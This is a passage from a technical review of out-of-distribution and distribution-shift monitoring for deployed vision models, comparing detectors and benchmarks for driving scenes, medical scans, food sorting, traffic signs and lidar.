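Even a correct alarm may not require action. In another simulation, Cai and Koutsoukos painted lines on the road to mislead a self-driving network. Their detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for monitors that ignore changes unless the model's performance becomes substantially worse.

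*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks a model's average error since deployment. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on this average exceeds an upper limit on the original error by more than a set tolerance. True labels are expensive, so a second network labels most of the inputs, and a few true labels correct its bias.

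One test gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the tolerance at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a method that used only the true labels. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test. These delays are long for settings that allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm.

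Averaging over the whole deployment also makes the monitor slow to react to late changes. Suppose the tolerance is a rise of 5 percentage points in the average error rate, and the error rate jumps by 10 points after 10,000 normal steps. The average takes another 10,000 steps to reach the tolerance, even if every error is known.

WATCH adapts to mild changes. It trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and uses it to give more weight to reference examples that resemble the new inputs. If 20-year-olds become more common among a hospital's patients, for example, the reference scores of 20-year-olds count for more. The weighted martingale then grows only if this adjustment fails or the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. When Prinster and colleagues slightly brightened fewer than half of the images in a CIFAR-10 stream, an ordinary martingale quickly raised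 an alarm but the weighted one did not. The weighted martingale raised an alarm when 70% of the images had the strongest brightening. The method needs the true label soon after each prediction, which may be possible in a hospital but usually isn't in a moving car.

Whether a shift counts as harmful can also depend on the number of examples. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) counts a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than chance could plausibly explain, which is 4.8 percentage points for 1,280 examples. With 5,000 examples the threshold would be 2.4 points, so a 3-point fall would count as harmful instead of benign. In one of the study's datasets, accuracy improved even though the inputs changed considerably.

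Without any labels, some of these cases are impossible to separate. Suppose unusual-looking inputs become more common. They may be normal inputs whose distribution has drifted, or outliers that look exactly like rare normal inputs, and the unlabelled stream is the same either way. Balachandran proved that if a detector must keep its false-alarm rate at or below α in the first case, the share of outliers it can catch in the second is at most

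α / (π + α(1 − π)),

where π is the share of outliers. With α = 0.1 and π = 0.05, this is 69%.

A detector can get worse if it learns from its own unlabelled decisions. Balachandran tested one that added the most abnormal-looking inputs to a list of OOD examples. When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the list soon consisted of normal inputs, and the AUROC fell by an average of 0.163. *ASAT* (2025) instead uses human feedback. It updates the score and the threshold as reviewers identify OOD inputs, and keeps an estimated error rate below a fixed limit.

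## Monitoring whole images in driving, medicine and industrial inspection

Road scenes, medical scans and pictures from a sorting machine look quite different from the web photographs in most benchmarks. The monitors in this section mostly give each image a single score, so an alarm means that something in the image is unusual but does not show where. FPR95 is again the share of OOD images that a detector misses when it falsely flags 5% of normal ones.

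### Road scenes

In *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022) built an early monitor of this kind. They trained a network to tell each training image apart from all the others, which gives similar scenes similar feature vectors without any labels. They scaled each feature vector v to length one and fitted a von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(κ μ · v), where μ is the average direction of the training vectors and κ sets how tightly they cluster around it. This density ranks images by how closely their vectors point in the average direction.

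Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, instead took features from the existing foundation models CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions of what to look for. They tested 19 networks from these four families with five scores: two based on average similarity to the training images, a one-class SVM, a mixture of Gaussians and a normalizing flow.

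The training data came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, mostly in Germany. The OOD images included real cargo lying on the road (Lost and Found), objects that a generative model had painted into Cityscapes scenes, simulated weather, and roads in India. For real bad weather, the team used ACDC, which pairs each foggy, dark, rainy or snowy scene with a clear-weather picture of the same place. In those tests, they trained the monitor on ACDC's clear-weather pictures.

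The table gives the FPR95 for single images. One column shows the best combination overall, a flow fitted to features from Grounding DINO's Swin-B network, and the other shows the best combination on each test.

| OOD images | Swin-B with flow | Best on each test |
|---|---|---|
| Real cargo on the road | 16% | 16% |
| Inserted objects | 2% | 2% |
| Light simulated fog | 36% | 36% |
| Thick simulated fog | 0% | 0% |
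| Simulated lens flare | 5% | 5% |
| Simulated raindrops on the lens | 0% | 0% |
| Real fog | 8% | 2% |
| Real night | 2% | 2% |
| Real rain | 35% | 14% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |
| Indian roads | 0% | 0% |

The last column is slightly optimistic, because it picks the winner among 95 combinations using the test images themselves.

The choice of score mattered much more here than in the tests by Barkley and colleagues, where two detectors converged as the networks grew. With the same Swin-B network, a mixture of Gaussians missed 58% of the images with inserted objects, while the flow missed 2%. Larger networks did not reliably help. With a flow, the four sizes of DINOv2 missed between 48% and 70% of thick-fog images, and the largest missed 54%.

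The best combination is also slow. On a data-centre graphics processor, the Swin-B network processed 16 full-resolution images a second, about half the output of a 30-frame-per-second camera. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames or shrinking the images.

### Light fog and wet roads

Light fog was the hardest to detect, although it changes the whole image. The best combination missed more than a third of the foggy images, compared with 16% of the images with a piece of cargo, which may cover only a small part of the road.

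Averaging scores over a window of frames would probably help, because fog lasts for many frames. If the scores are Gaussian, the best detector's AUROC of 0.86 means that fog shifts the mean score by about 1.5 standard deviations. A test on the mean of five scores, from frames far enough apart to be independent, would then detect the fog about 96% of the time at the same 5% false-alarm rate. Keser and colleagues tested only single images, whereas the aerial-image study by Almansour and Tonguz tested both kinds of detector.

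The two rain tests used different kinds of images. The simulated rain consists of drops on the lens, which distort the picture directly, and the flow detected all of it. ACDC's rain images mostly show the aftermath of rain, such as wet roads, and the same detector missed 35% of them. The tests also used different training images, so the gap can't be attributed to the difference between real and simulated rain alone. Still, a good result on simulated lens drops is little evidence that a monitor will detect a wet road.

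The weather tests measured whether the monitor detected the change in weather, not whether the car's perception got worse, so they don't show whether failing to flag a wet road is dangerous.

### Standard detectors on a segmentation network

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel. Keser and colleagues ran several standard detectors on one that had been trained on Cityscapes, with a ResNet-50 at its core. The table compares their AUROCs with that of the flow on Grounding DINO features:

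| Detector | Real cargo | Inserted objects | Thick fog | Raindrops on lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Largest logit | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| ODIN | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Flow, Grounding DINO | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The energy score was no better than guessing on any of the four. For small objects, the reason may be dilution, since they affect the logits of only a few pixels and a whole-image score combines all pixels. Dilution would not explain the failure on thick fog, which affects nearly every pixel.

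GradNorm measures the size of the gradient that would push the network's predictions towards an even spread over the classes. It detected fog and raindrops almost perfectly but not inserted objects.

The comparison favours the flow because it uses a larger network with much broader training. A flow on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet gives a fairer comparison. Its AUROCs were 0.75 for real cargo, 0.87 for inserted objects, 0.93 for thick fog and 0.97 for raindrops, still well above those of the energy score. General-purpose features were evidently more useful here than the logits of a network trained for segmentation.

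### The object or the rest of the scene

An FPR95 of 16% on Lost and Found may partly reflect how well a detector recognizes images from that collection, rather than how well it detects lost cargo. The images show German cities under conditions similar to those in Cityscapes, but they were filmed on different occasions, so the streets, light and traffic could all differ. In an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, an object 100 pixels wide and high covers 0.5% of the area, and a score for the whole image can respond to anything in the other 99.5%.

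Some of the results suggest that these methods respond more to the scene than to the object. GradNorm's AUROC was 0.80 on real cargo but 0.45 on inserted objects, which suggests that it hardly reacts to a new object in a familiar street. Average similarity with Grounding DINO's Swin-B features shows the same pattern, with 0.88 for real cargo and 0.60 for inserted objects. Differences in the size or kind of object might also explain these gaps.

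The inserted objects are better evidence of sensitivity to objects, because the surrounding scenes come from Cityscapes itself. The flow missed only 2% of the inserted objects. However, a generative model can leave faint traces in the area it repaints, and a density model might detect those traces instead of the object.

Keser and colleagues do not report two controls that would help show whether the monitor responds to the objects: pictures of the Lost and Found streets with no cargo, and Cityscapes scenes in which the generative model had repainted a patch of empty road. If the monitor flagged these as often as the original test images, it would not be responding to the objects. Whatever the controls showed, a system that must steer around the cargo would still need detection at the level of pixels or boxes.

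### Discarding unfamiliar images

Keser and colleagues also asked whether the score identifies images that a perception network handles badly. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, ran them on images of Indian roads, and kept only the 75%, 50% or 25% of images that were most familiar according to the flow on Grounding DINO features.

They measured performance by mean intersection over union. For each class, this divides the area where the prediction and the true label overlap by the total area that either one covers, and then averages over the classes. The table gives the results in percent:

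| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

All three networks improved at every step, so the score carries some information about errors, even though it comes from a separate model. But the gain is modest, since discarding three quarters of the images raised the ResNet-50 result by only 5.8 percentage points.

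The experiment also differs from how a monitor would operate. With the usual threshold, the flow flags essentially every Indian image, which would leave nothing to segment. The team instead ranked images that were all OOD. This shows that degrees of unfamiliarity are informative, but it doesn't show that the alarm threshold is well chosen. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that discarding an image assumes a perfect fallback, such as a backup driver who always takes over successfully.

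### SafeML and windows of driving data

Farhad and colleagues build on SafeML, a batch method that compares the cumulative distributions of training and operating data using distances such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS), Cramér–von Mises and Wasserstein. For a single feature, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative curves. *Q-SafeML* (2025) reports that SafeML is one of the few techniques cited in DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning.

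During development, the engineer stores the cumulative distribution of every feature for each class. In operation, SafeML collects inputs in a buffer, groups them by predicted class, and computes their distance from the stored distributions. Earlier versions left the buffer size and alarm threshold to the user.

In the power analysis of Farhad and colleagues, the size of the shift is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their common standard deviation. For two samples of n inputs each, the formula for the window length becomes

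n = 2((z_α/2 + z_β)/d)²,

with a two-sided false-alarm rate α. In their driving simulator, the largest answer was 91. This corresponds to d = 0.415 at a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. They added a margin of about 30% and used 120, or four seconds at 30 frames a second.

The calculation assumes independent inputs, but neighbouring frames are not independent. Cohen's d describes only a difference in means, while SafeML's distances also respond to other changes, so the margin is a rough allowance.

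In the simulator, a model classified driving style as safe, moderate or dangerous, so this test covered driving behaviour rather than road images. On the full test set, the average KS distance from the training data was 0.019 for correctly classified inputs and 0.083 for misclassified ones, which are used to set the initial threshold.

A distance measured on a large test set is a poor threshold for a small window. Even when nothing has changed, 120 independent inputs have an average KS distance of about 0.08 from a large reference set, so a threshold of 0.083 would cause frequent false alarms. Farhad and colleagues handle this by raising the threshold in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and plotting how the rates of true and false alarms change.

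An alarm counted as true when the model had misclassified all 120 inputs in the window, and as false when it had classified 96 of them correctly. Windows between these two cases are harder to judge and probably more common. The trade-off between true and false alarms was much worse for dangerous driving than for moderate driving. The rates appear only as curves, so the miss rate can't be compared exactly with those of the single-image monitors.

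The traffic-sign test used a standard German dataset. The classifier was 99.7% accurate, which left too few errors to study, so the team removed one class from training and treated its signs as unknown. This lowered accuracy to 97.5%. With features from the last layer, a suitable threshold completely separated the misclassified images from the correctly classified ones.

That separation required sorting the images by whether the classifier was right, which a monitor in operation cannot do. At 97.5% accuracy, an ordinary window of 120 signs contains about three errors, which would barely change the distance. The result is therefore better evidence that a monitor can detect a long run of unknown signs than that it can detect occasional ones. *Q-SafeML* still described tuning thresholds as a challenge in 2025.

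### Medical images

Single-scan detection in medicine can be considerably harder than in the driving tests. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested detectors on MedOOD, a curated set of 3D medical images, using a 3D ResNet-18. The study's own method fits a normalizing flow to features from all five stages of the network.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.466 | 100% |
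| ViM | 0.807 | 76.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.809 | 76.1% |
| Flow on five stages | 0.846 | 67.7% |

If the study follows the usual convention for FPR95, even the flow missed about two in three OOD scans at a 5% false-alarm rate. The flow's AUROC was significantly higher than ViM's (p = 0.01), so the improvement is probably real, but a hospital could not rely on the flow to catch unsuitable scans. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) provides more OOD benchmarks for medical imaging.

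Other medical shifts appear only across many patients. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, describe a model used in hospitals where the image quality is poorer than in its training data, or where the mix of ethnic groups is different. In the second case, each image might look ordinary. They simulated the monitoring of a medical product already in use and evaluated three shift detectors based on deep learning.

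An alarm about a batch of medical images can also have an innocent cause, because a clinic may simply start to see more sick patients. Javanbakhat and colleagues applied their test to photographs of 200 healthy retinas and 200 with diabetic eye disease of varying severity. This change is exactly what a diagnostic model should handle. Their method helps a reviewer to recognise it by showing which regions of an image contribute to the test statistic S. For each grid of activations Aₖ in the last convolutional layer, it averages the derivative of S over the grid to get a weight αₖ. The map for an image is

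M = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).

The patients have probably changed if the map highlights lesions, but the camera is a more likely cause if it highlights the edge of the picture. These maps help explain a difference that the test has found, but they do not show how often the test would miss one. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) covers the related problem of monitoring chest X-rays without labels, where a detectable shift may be harmless.

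### Sorting food

Industrial sorting gives researchers far more control over the images. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) dropped objects past the camera of a prototype sorting machine and collected 3.1 million pictures in 444 classes, from varieties of wheat to broken glass. Each picture shows a different object against the same blue background. People who had not worked on the collection checked 63,936 pictures and found 25 with unexpected contents, so contamination like that in the ImageNet test sets cannot explain the errors on this dataset.

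The benchmark has four classification tasks. The smallest covers seven almond products and the largest covers 324 kinds of food. Near-OOD images show other foods, and far-OOD images show things such as stones and glass. The benchmark also includes 25 types of synthetic image that imitate camera faults and corrupted data.

Krumpl and colleagues argue that throwing away 5% of good food is usually unacceptable, so they also report FPR99, the miss rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table gives averages over the four tasks and two small networks, a ResNet-18 and a compact transformer:

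| Detector | Other food, 5% false alarms | Other food, 1% | Non-food, 5% | Non-food, 1% | Synthetic, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 36.9% | 2.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8% | 65.5% | 33.6% | 57.9% | 35.1% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 66.8% | 32.4% | 56.6% | 23.9% |
| Energy | 59.8% | 78.7% | 48.6% | 69.8% | 68.9% |
| SCALE | 60.9% | 80.7% | 46.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| Softmax baseline | 68.8% | 87.8% | 60.7% | 82.5% | 79.7% |

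GRAM, the best of the 22 detectors, measures how strongly pairs of channels respond together within each of several layers of the network. It then adds up how far these values fall outside the range seen in training. It works rather like a bounding-box monitor applied to correlations.

Suppose a million objects pass through the machine and 100 of them are not food. At a 5% false-alarm rate, GRAM would miss about 20 of them and reject 50,000 good items. At 1%, it would miss about 37 and reject 10,000 good items. A false alarm here wastes one almond, whereas a car that brakes for no reason may cause an accident, so a factory might reasonably accept a false-alarm rate that would be too high for a car.

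Some individual results were alarmingly worse than the averages. On the almond task with a ResNet-18, GRAM missed 90.6% of wood pellets, 57.6% of cigarette butts and 31.6% of one class of glass shards at a 5% false-alarm rate. The glass shards resembled almond shells in outline, but a person can easily tell wood pellets and cigarette butts from almonds.

SCALE and related methods do well on ImageNet but poorly here. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the features. The distance between classes was 3.67 times the spread within them in the 324-class food task, compared with 1.31 times in ImageNet. Tight clusters suit detectors that use distances. The two ratios come from different networks, so the data may not be the only cause of the difference.

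Pretraining greatly helped some detectors but not others. On the almond task, the team compared a small convolutional network, ConvNeXt-P, with and without ImageNet pretraining. Pretraining cut ViM's FPR95 for other foods from 84.1% to 30.7%. GRAM's FPR95 rose from 35.0% to 36.7% for other foods and from 22.4% to 40.2% for non-food objects.

CLIP performed poorly when given only the names of the almond products. It classified 20% of the normal images correctly, or 35% after the team improved the descriptions. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the MCM score missed 96% of other foods and 99% of non-food objects. A version also trained on a few normal images was 78% accurate but still missed about 90% of both. CLIP's web training data probably contained few pictures like these. The driving study fitted a density to the CLIP features of thousands of normal images instead of matching images to names.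 Krumpl and colleagues did not test that approach with CLIP.

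## Finding unknown objects within a scene

A car must locate an object on the road to steer around it, and a single score for the whole image doesn't give a location. Detectors can instead score each pixel, region or bounding box separately. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that natural images contain several objects, and that a system can handle an unfamiliar one safely if it identifies which part of the image is abnormal.

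### From class probabilities to a map

A segmentation network computes logits for every pixel, so most classifier scores also work pixel by pixel. With the softmax baseline, the score of the pixel in row i and column j is

s(i, j) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ(i, j).

Together these scores form a map in which unknown objects should stand out, but sometimes they don't. *Fishyscapes* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dog in the street that a segmentation network labelled as road with high confidence.

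The map also produces false alarms along the outlines of familiar objects. Where a parked car meets the road, the network may not locate the edge exactly and may give a pixel there a probability of 0.5 for "road" and 0.5 for "car". The pixel then scores 0.5, although it belongs to a known class. If the car's outline is 600 pixels long and the uncertain band is four pixels wide, the band contains 2,400 pixels, compared with 2,000 for an unknown object measuring 50 by 40 pixels. Deleting small flagged regions removes some of these false alarms, but it can also remove small obstacles.

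### Masks and regions

Newer segmentation networks, such as Mask2Former, divide the image into regions before naming them. Each of a fixed number of "queries" q produces a mask m_q(i, j), with values between 0 and 1, and a set of class probabilities c_q(k). A query can also choose "no object". The value of class k at a pixel is

Pₖ(i, j) = Σ_q c_q(k) m_q(i, j).

These values needn't add up to one, so a pixel can have low values for every class. The table shows three invented pixels in a scene with two classes:

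| Pixel | Road | Car | 1 − largest value | 1 − sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Edge of a car | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Unknown object | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Using the sum removes the false alarm at the edge, because the two known classes together account for the pixel. The detector RbA ("rejected by all") works this way. Masks also help because the network labels each region as a whole, which reduces scattered errors. But if the network confidently includes the unknown object in the road mask, neither score will reveal it.

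Another approach draws boxes around high-scoring pixels and passes them to a foundation model that outlines the object in each box. *OoDDINO* (2025) combines pixel scores with the object detector Grounding DINO. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that such chains of large models are too slow for a car. Their detector adds a small branch to a single segmentation network. The branch produces masks of unknown objects using its own queries, which can attend only to parts of the image where the softmax map exceeds 0.1.

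Mu and colleagues also object to the usual training data, in which researchers paste foreign objects into street scenes. From such images, a network can learn to detect unusual textures without learning where objects belong, for example that a traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane. They moved familiar background objects onto the road in more than 6,000 training images and had people remove implausible results, such as floating objects. This broadens the task, because an object in a strange place may belong to a known class.

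Location information can also improve detection without retraining. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds spatial filtering to an existing network. Its false alarm rate on small road obstacles was 2.4 percentage points lower than that of Maskomaly, another mask-based detector, but the two performed about equally on large, conspicuous anomalies.

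### Fishyscapes

The Fishyscapes benchmark tests detectors trained on Cityscapes. For its Static set, Blum and colleagues pasted objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes into Cityscapes scenes. They released 30 images and kept 1,000 hidden. They designed the Web set, which uses objects from recent internet images, to change every three months so that nobody could tune a detector to it. The Lost & Found set comes from the photographs of real cargo used in the whole-image tests, and has 100 public and 275 hidden images. Blum and colleagues relabelled these images and removed scenes in which the "hazards" were children or bicycles, which Cityscapes already contains.

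Pixel benchmarks treat anomalies as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that a detector flags when it finds 95% of anomalous ones. The main measure is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and AP averages it over all detection rates. A random score has an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is 0.003 on Lost & Found.

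These are some of the results from 2019:

| Detector | Lost & Found, AP | Lost & Found, false alarms | Static, AP | Static, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.018 | 44.8% | 0.129 | 39.8% |
| Extra "void" class | 0.103 | 22.1% | 0.450 | 19.4% |
| Dirichlet network | 0.343 | 47.4% | 0.313 | 84.6% |
| Flow on features | 0.043 | 47.2% | 0.621 | 17.4% |

The void class covers Cityscapes pixels that fit none of the usual classes. The Dirichlet network learns to give such pixels a wide spread of possible class probabilities. Both methods required retraining the segmentation network, which lowered its mean intersection over union on ordinary street scenes from 80% to about 70%. The flow left the network unchanged.

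The flow's success on pasted objects apparently came partly from detecting traces of the pasting. On the Web set, its AP was 0.789 in March 2019 but 0.419 in June, after Blum and colleagues had blended the objects into the scenes more carefully. The void class improved slightly over the same period, from 0.529 to 0.568, so the new objects were probably not harder to detect in general.

By 2026 the Static set was nearly solved, with LARAD reaching an AP of 0.980 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. On Lost & Found, Mu and colleagues found that a detector called PixOOD had the best AP in their comparison, 0.936, while LARAD reached 0.778. They attribute LARAD's weaker result to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects.

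Progress since 2019 is hard to measure exactly. Some recent Lost & Found figures match results on the public images, not the hidden ones. The segmentation networks have also changed. *OoDDINO* reports an AP of 0.403 on Lost & Found even for the softmax baseline, so the improvement doesn't come only from better anomaly scores.

### SegmentMeIfYouCan

To include more varied real objects, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) built two test sets in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* and kept the labels private. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images from around the world, each of a different scene, with 26 kinds of anomaly such as animals and unusual vehicles. An anomaly can appear anywhere in the image and cover up to 40% of it. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 31 kinds of obstacle, including stuffed toys and tree stumps, and its evaluation covers only the road.

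The obstacle task is to find which parts of the road are blocked, whether or not the object blocking them belongs to a known class. This avoids the need to decide what counts as an anomaly. For example, it can be unclear whether a rickshaw belongs to the class "car", but a driver must avoid it either way.

The table combines early results from Chan and colleagues with later ones listed by Mu and colleagues. Maximised entropy, the best detector in 2021, applies outlier exposure to pixels. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) presents Mask2Anomaly, a mask-based method. UNO and MultiShiftSeg are more recent detectors.

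| Detector | Anomalies, AP | Anomalies, false alarms | Obstacles, AP | Obstacles, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.280 | 72.0% | 0.157 | 16.6% |
| Maximised entropy | 0.855 | 15.0% | 0.851 | 0.8% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 0.887 | 14.6% | 0.933 | 0.2% |
| UNO | 0.963 | 2.0% | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| OoDDINO | 0.856 | 7.7% | 0.945 | 0.05% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 0.919 | 4.9% | 0.953 | 0.07% |
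| LARAD | 0.966 | 2.5% | 0.906 | 0.07% |

Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter because obstacles are rare. In RoadObstacle21, obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels and clear road makes up 39%. At the threshold that finds 95% of obstacle pixels, only 1.7% of the pixels that the softmax baseline flags belong to an obstacle. The share is 27% for maximised entropy and 81% for LARAD and MultiShiftSeg.

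A method's success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. PixOOD, which performed best on Lost & Found, had an AP of 0.964 on RoadAnomaly, an older public collection. On RoadAnomaly21, which extends that collection, its AP was 0.689 and its false-alarm rate was 54%. Tuning to the public images might explain part of the gap, and so might the greater variety of the new images.

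### Counting objects instead of pixels

Pixel measures give most weight to large objects. Suppose a test contains a cow that covers 90,000 pixels and nine boxes that cover 100 pixels each. A detector that finds only the cow detects 99% of the anomalous pixels but only one object in ten.

Chan and colleagues therefore also score connected regions. For a true region k, let K̂ be all the predicted regions that touch it, and let A be the pixels of other true regions. The overlap is

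sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K̂| / |(k ∪ K̂) \ A|.

If an object has 100 pixels and the prediction covers 80 of them plus 20 pixels of road, the overlap score is 80/120 = 0.67. If the same prediction also covers 50 pixels of a neighbouring unknown object, the score stays at 0.67, because the formula excludes those pixels. For driving, detecting that the area is blocked matters more than telling whether one object or two are blocking it.

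The object counts as found if its overlap exceeds a threshold τ. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if the share of its pixels that lie on true anomalies is at most τ. The summary measure is

F₁ = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms),

averaged over values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

With τ = 0.5, the softmax baseline found 62 of the 388 obstacles and produced 1,503 false regions, more than four per image. Maximised entropy found 211 obstacles and produced 158 false regions. Its average F₁ was 0.542 on obstacles and 0.345 on anomalies, far below its pixel AP of about 0.85 on both.

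The gap has narrowed only partly. Mask2Anomaly has a pixel AP of 0.933 on obstacles but an average F₁ of 0.698. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) builds on Mask2Anomaly and reaches an F₁ of 0.701 on obstacles and 0.487 on anomalies. Even a detector that ranks most pixels correctly evidently still has difficulty outlining whole objects without adding false ones.

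These tests also cover a narrow range of conditions. Chan and colleagues left 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather out of their main experiments, and warn that a good score is not enough to certify a system for use on real roads. To widen the range, *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces a benchmark with more varied weather and driving scenes.

### Objects that a detector overlooks

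An object detector can fail on an unknown object by giving it a known label, such as calling a deer a horse, or by drawing no box around it. A detector typically produces about 1,000 candidate boxes, discards those with low confidence, and merges duplicates. OOD detection methods usually score only the boxes that remain, so they can catch a mislabelled object but not one without a box.

Object detectors tend to overlook unknown objects because they learn during training to find the known classes and ignore everything else as background. A segmentation network, however, scores every pixel, even where it doesn't recognise an object.

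*SAFE* (2023) shows that a score can work well on the boxes that remain. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues collect features for each box from four layers of the network, chosen because they expected unfamiliar inputs to produce unusually high activations there, the pattern that ReAct exploits. A small extra network learns to distinguish the features of training images from those of the same images after an adversarial attack has altered them slightly. SAFE needs no real outliers and leaves the object detector unchanged.

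On images from the OpenImages collection, SAFE reduced the FPR95 from 48.3% to 17.7%. FPR95 is again a miss rate, but it counts only the unknown objects that the detector has drawn boxes around. Suppose a scene contains 100 unknown objects, the detector draws boxes around 20 of them, and the score flags 18 of those boxes. The miss rate is then 10%, even though the system has missed 82 of the 100 objects.

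Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, measured how often a detector draws no box in the benchmark that SAFE and VOS used. An object detector trained on driving scenes drew none in 59% of the OpenImages test images and 45% of those from COCO, another collection of everyday photographs. The published AUROC and FPR95 values therefore describe only the remaining images. Some of those images also contained known classes, such as people, so a correct box around a person counted as a mistake.

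Montoya and colleagues removed these images, added new ones and checked the results by hand. They used the true positions of the unknown objects to count how many each system located and flagged. Their benchmark covers three object detector designs and many of the scores from image classification, including energy, nearest neighbours and ViM.

The systems missed most unknown objects. On average, they found about 14% of near-OOD objects, such as foxes when dogs were a known class. Of the objects least like the training data, logit-based methods found about 3% and feature-based methods about 9%. AUROC and FPR95 did not differ clearly between near and distant objects.

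Near-OOD inputs are usually the hardest to detect in image classification, but object detection reverses this pattern. A fox looks enough like a dog for the detector to draw a box around it, which gives the OOD score a chance to flag it. The resemblance also makes the detector more likely to label the fox as a dog. A very unfamiliar object is less likely to be mislabeled because the detector usually misses it entirely.

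Lowering the confidence threshold could reveal more unknown objects, but it would also keep more boxes that contain nothing of interest. The counts are imperfect because some unknown objects in the images have no label, and the benchmark scores detecting one of them as an error.

### Unfamiliar traffic signs

A traffic sign can be easy to locate yet belong to an unknown class, like the Chinese sign that Hodge and colleagues describe. A car may use one network to find signs and another to classify them. OOD detection for the second network is then an ordinary single-input problem, in which a sign from an unknown class is near-OOD and background passed on by mistake is far-OOD.

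Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, tested both cases on the Tsinghua dataset of traffic signs. They used contrastive training to learn the distances between feature vectors, with images of different classes at least a margin m apart. For two images whose feature vectors are a distance D apart, the loss is

½D² if the classes match, and ½ max(0, m − D)² if they differ.

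They compared this method with ODIN on signs from classes that neither network had seen. In one version of the test, they kept very similar signs, such as all the speed limits, on the same side of the split between known and unknown classes. In the other, they split the classes at random. The table gives the FPR95, again as a miss rate:

| OOD images | ODIN | Learned distances |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen signs, similar signs kept together | 8.7% | 5.2% |
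| Unseen signs, random split | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| Background patches, similar signs kept together | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Background patches, random split | 8.4% | 1.9% |

A random split can make "turn left" a known class and "turn right" an unknown one. With this kind of split, both methods missed about one unseen sign in five, and learning distances no longer helped. For unseen signs, the choice of split therefore mattered more than the choice of method.

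Training on background patches as example outliers did not help with unseen signs either. In the easier split, it reduced the error on other background patches to 0.01%, but the error on unseen signs rose from 5.2% to 8.7%. The network learned to reject things that are not signs, which does little to help it recognise that a sign is new.

### Lidar

A lidar scanner measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in three dimensions. An unknown object may consist of very few points. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, a box half a metre wide and high returns about 100 points at 10 metres, but only about four at 50 metres.

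Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, explain that sparse and incomplete scans, irregular sampling and varying density make it harder to separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. A distant car that returns a few points may be scored as more unusual than a nearby unknown object that returns hundreds. But lidar measures shape directly, which can reveal an obstacle the same colour as the road.

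Methods for lidar resemble those for images, but they score each point instead of each pixel. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) models the features of each known class and trains the network to keep the features of anomalies away from them. It uses the validation data from *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a lidar dataset for finding anomalies on the road.

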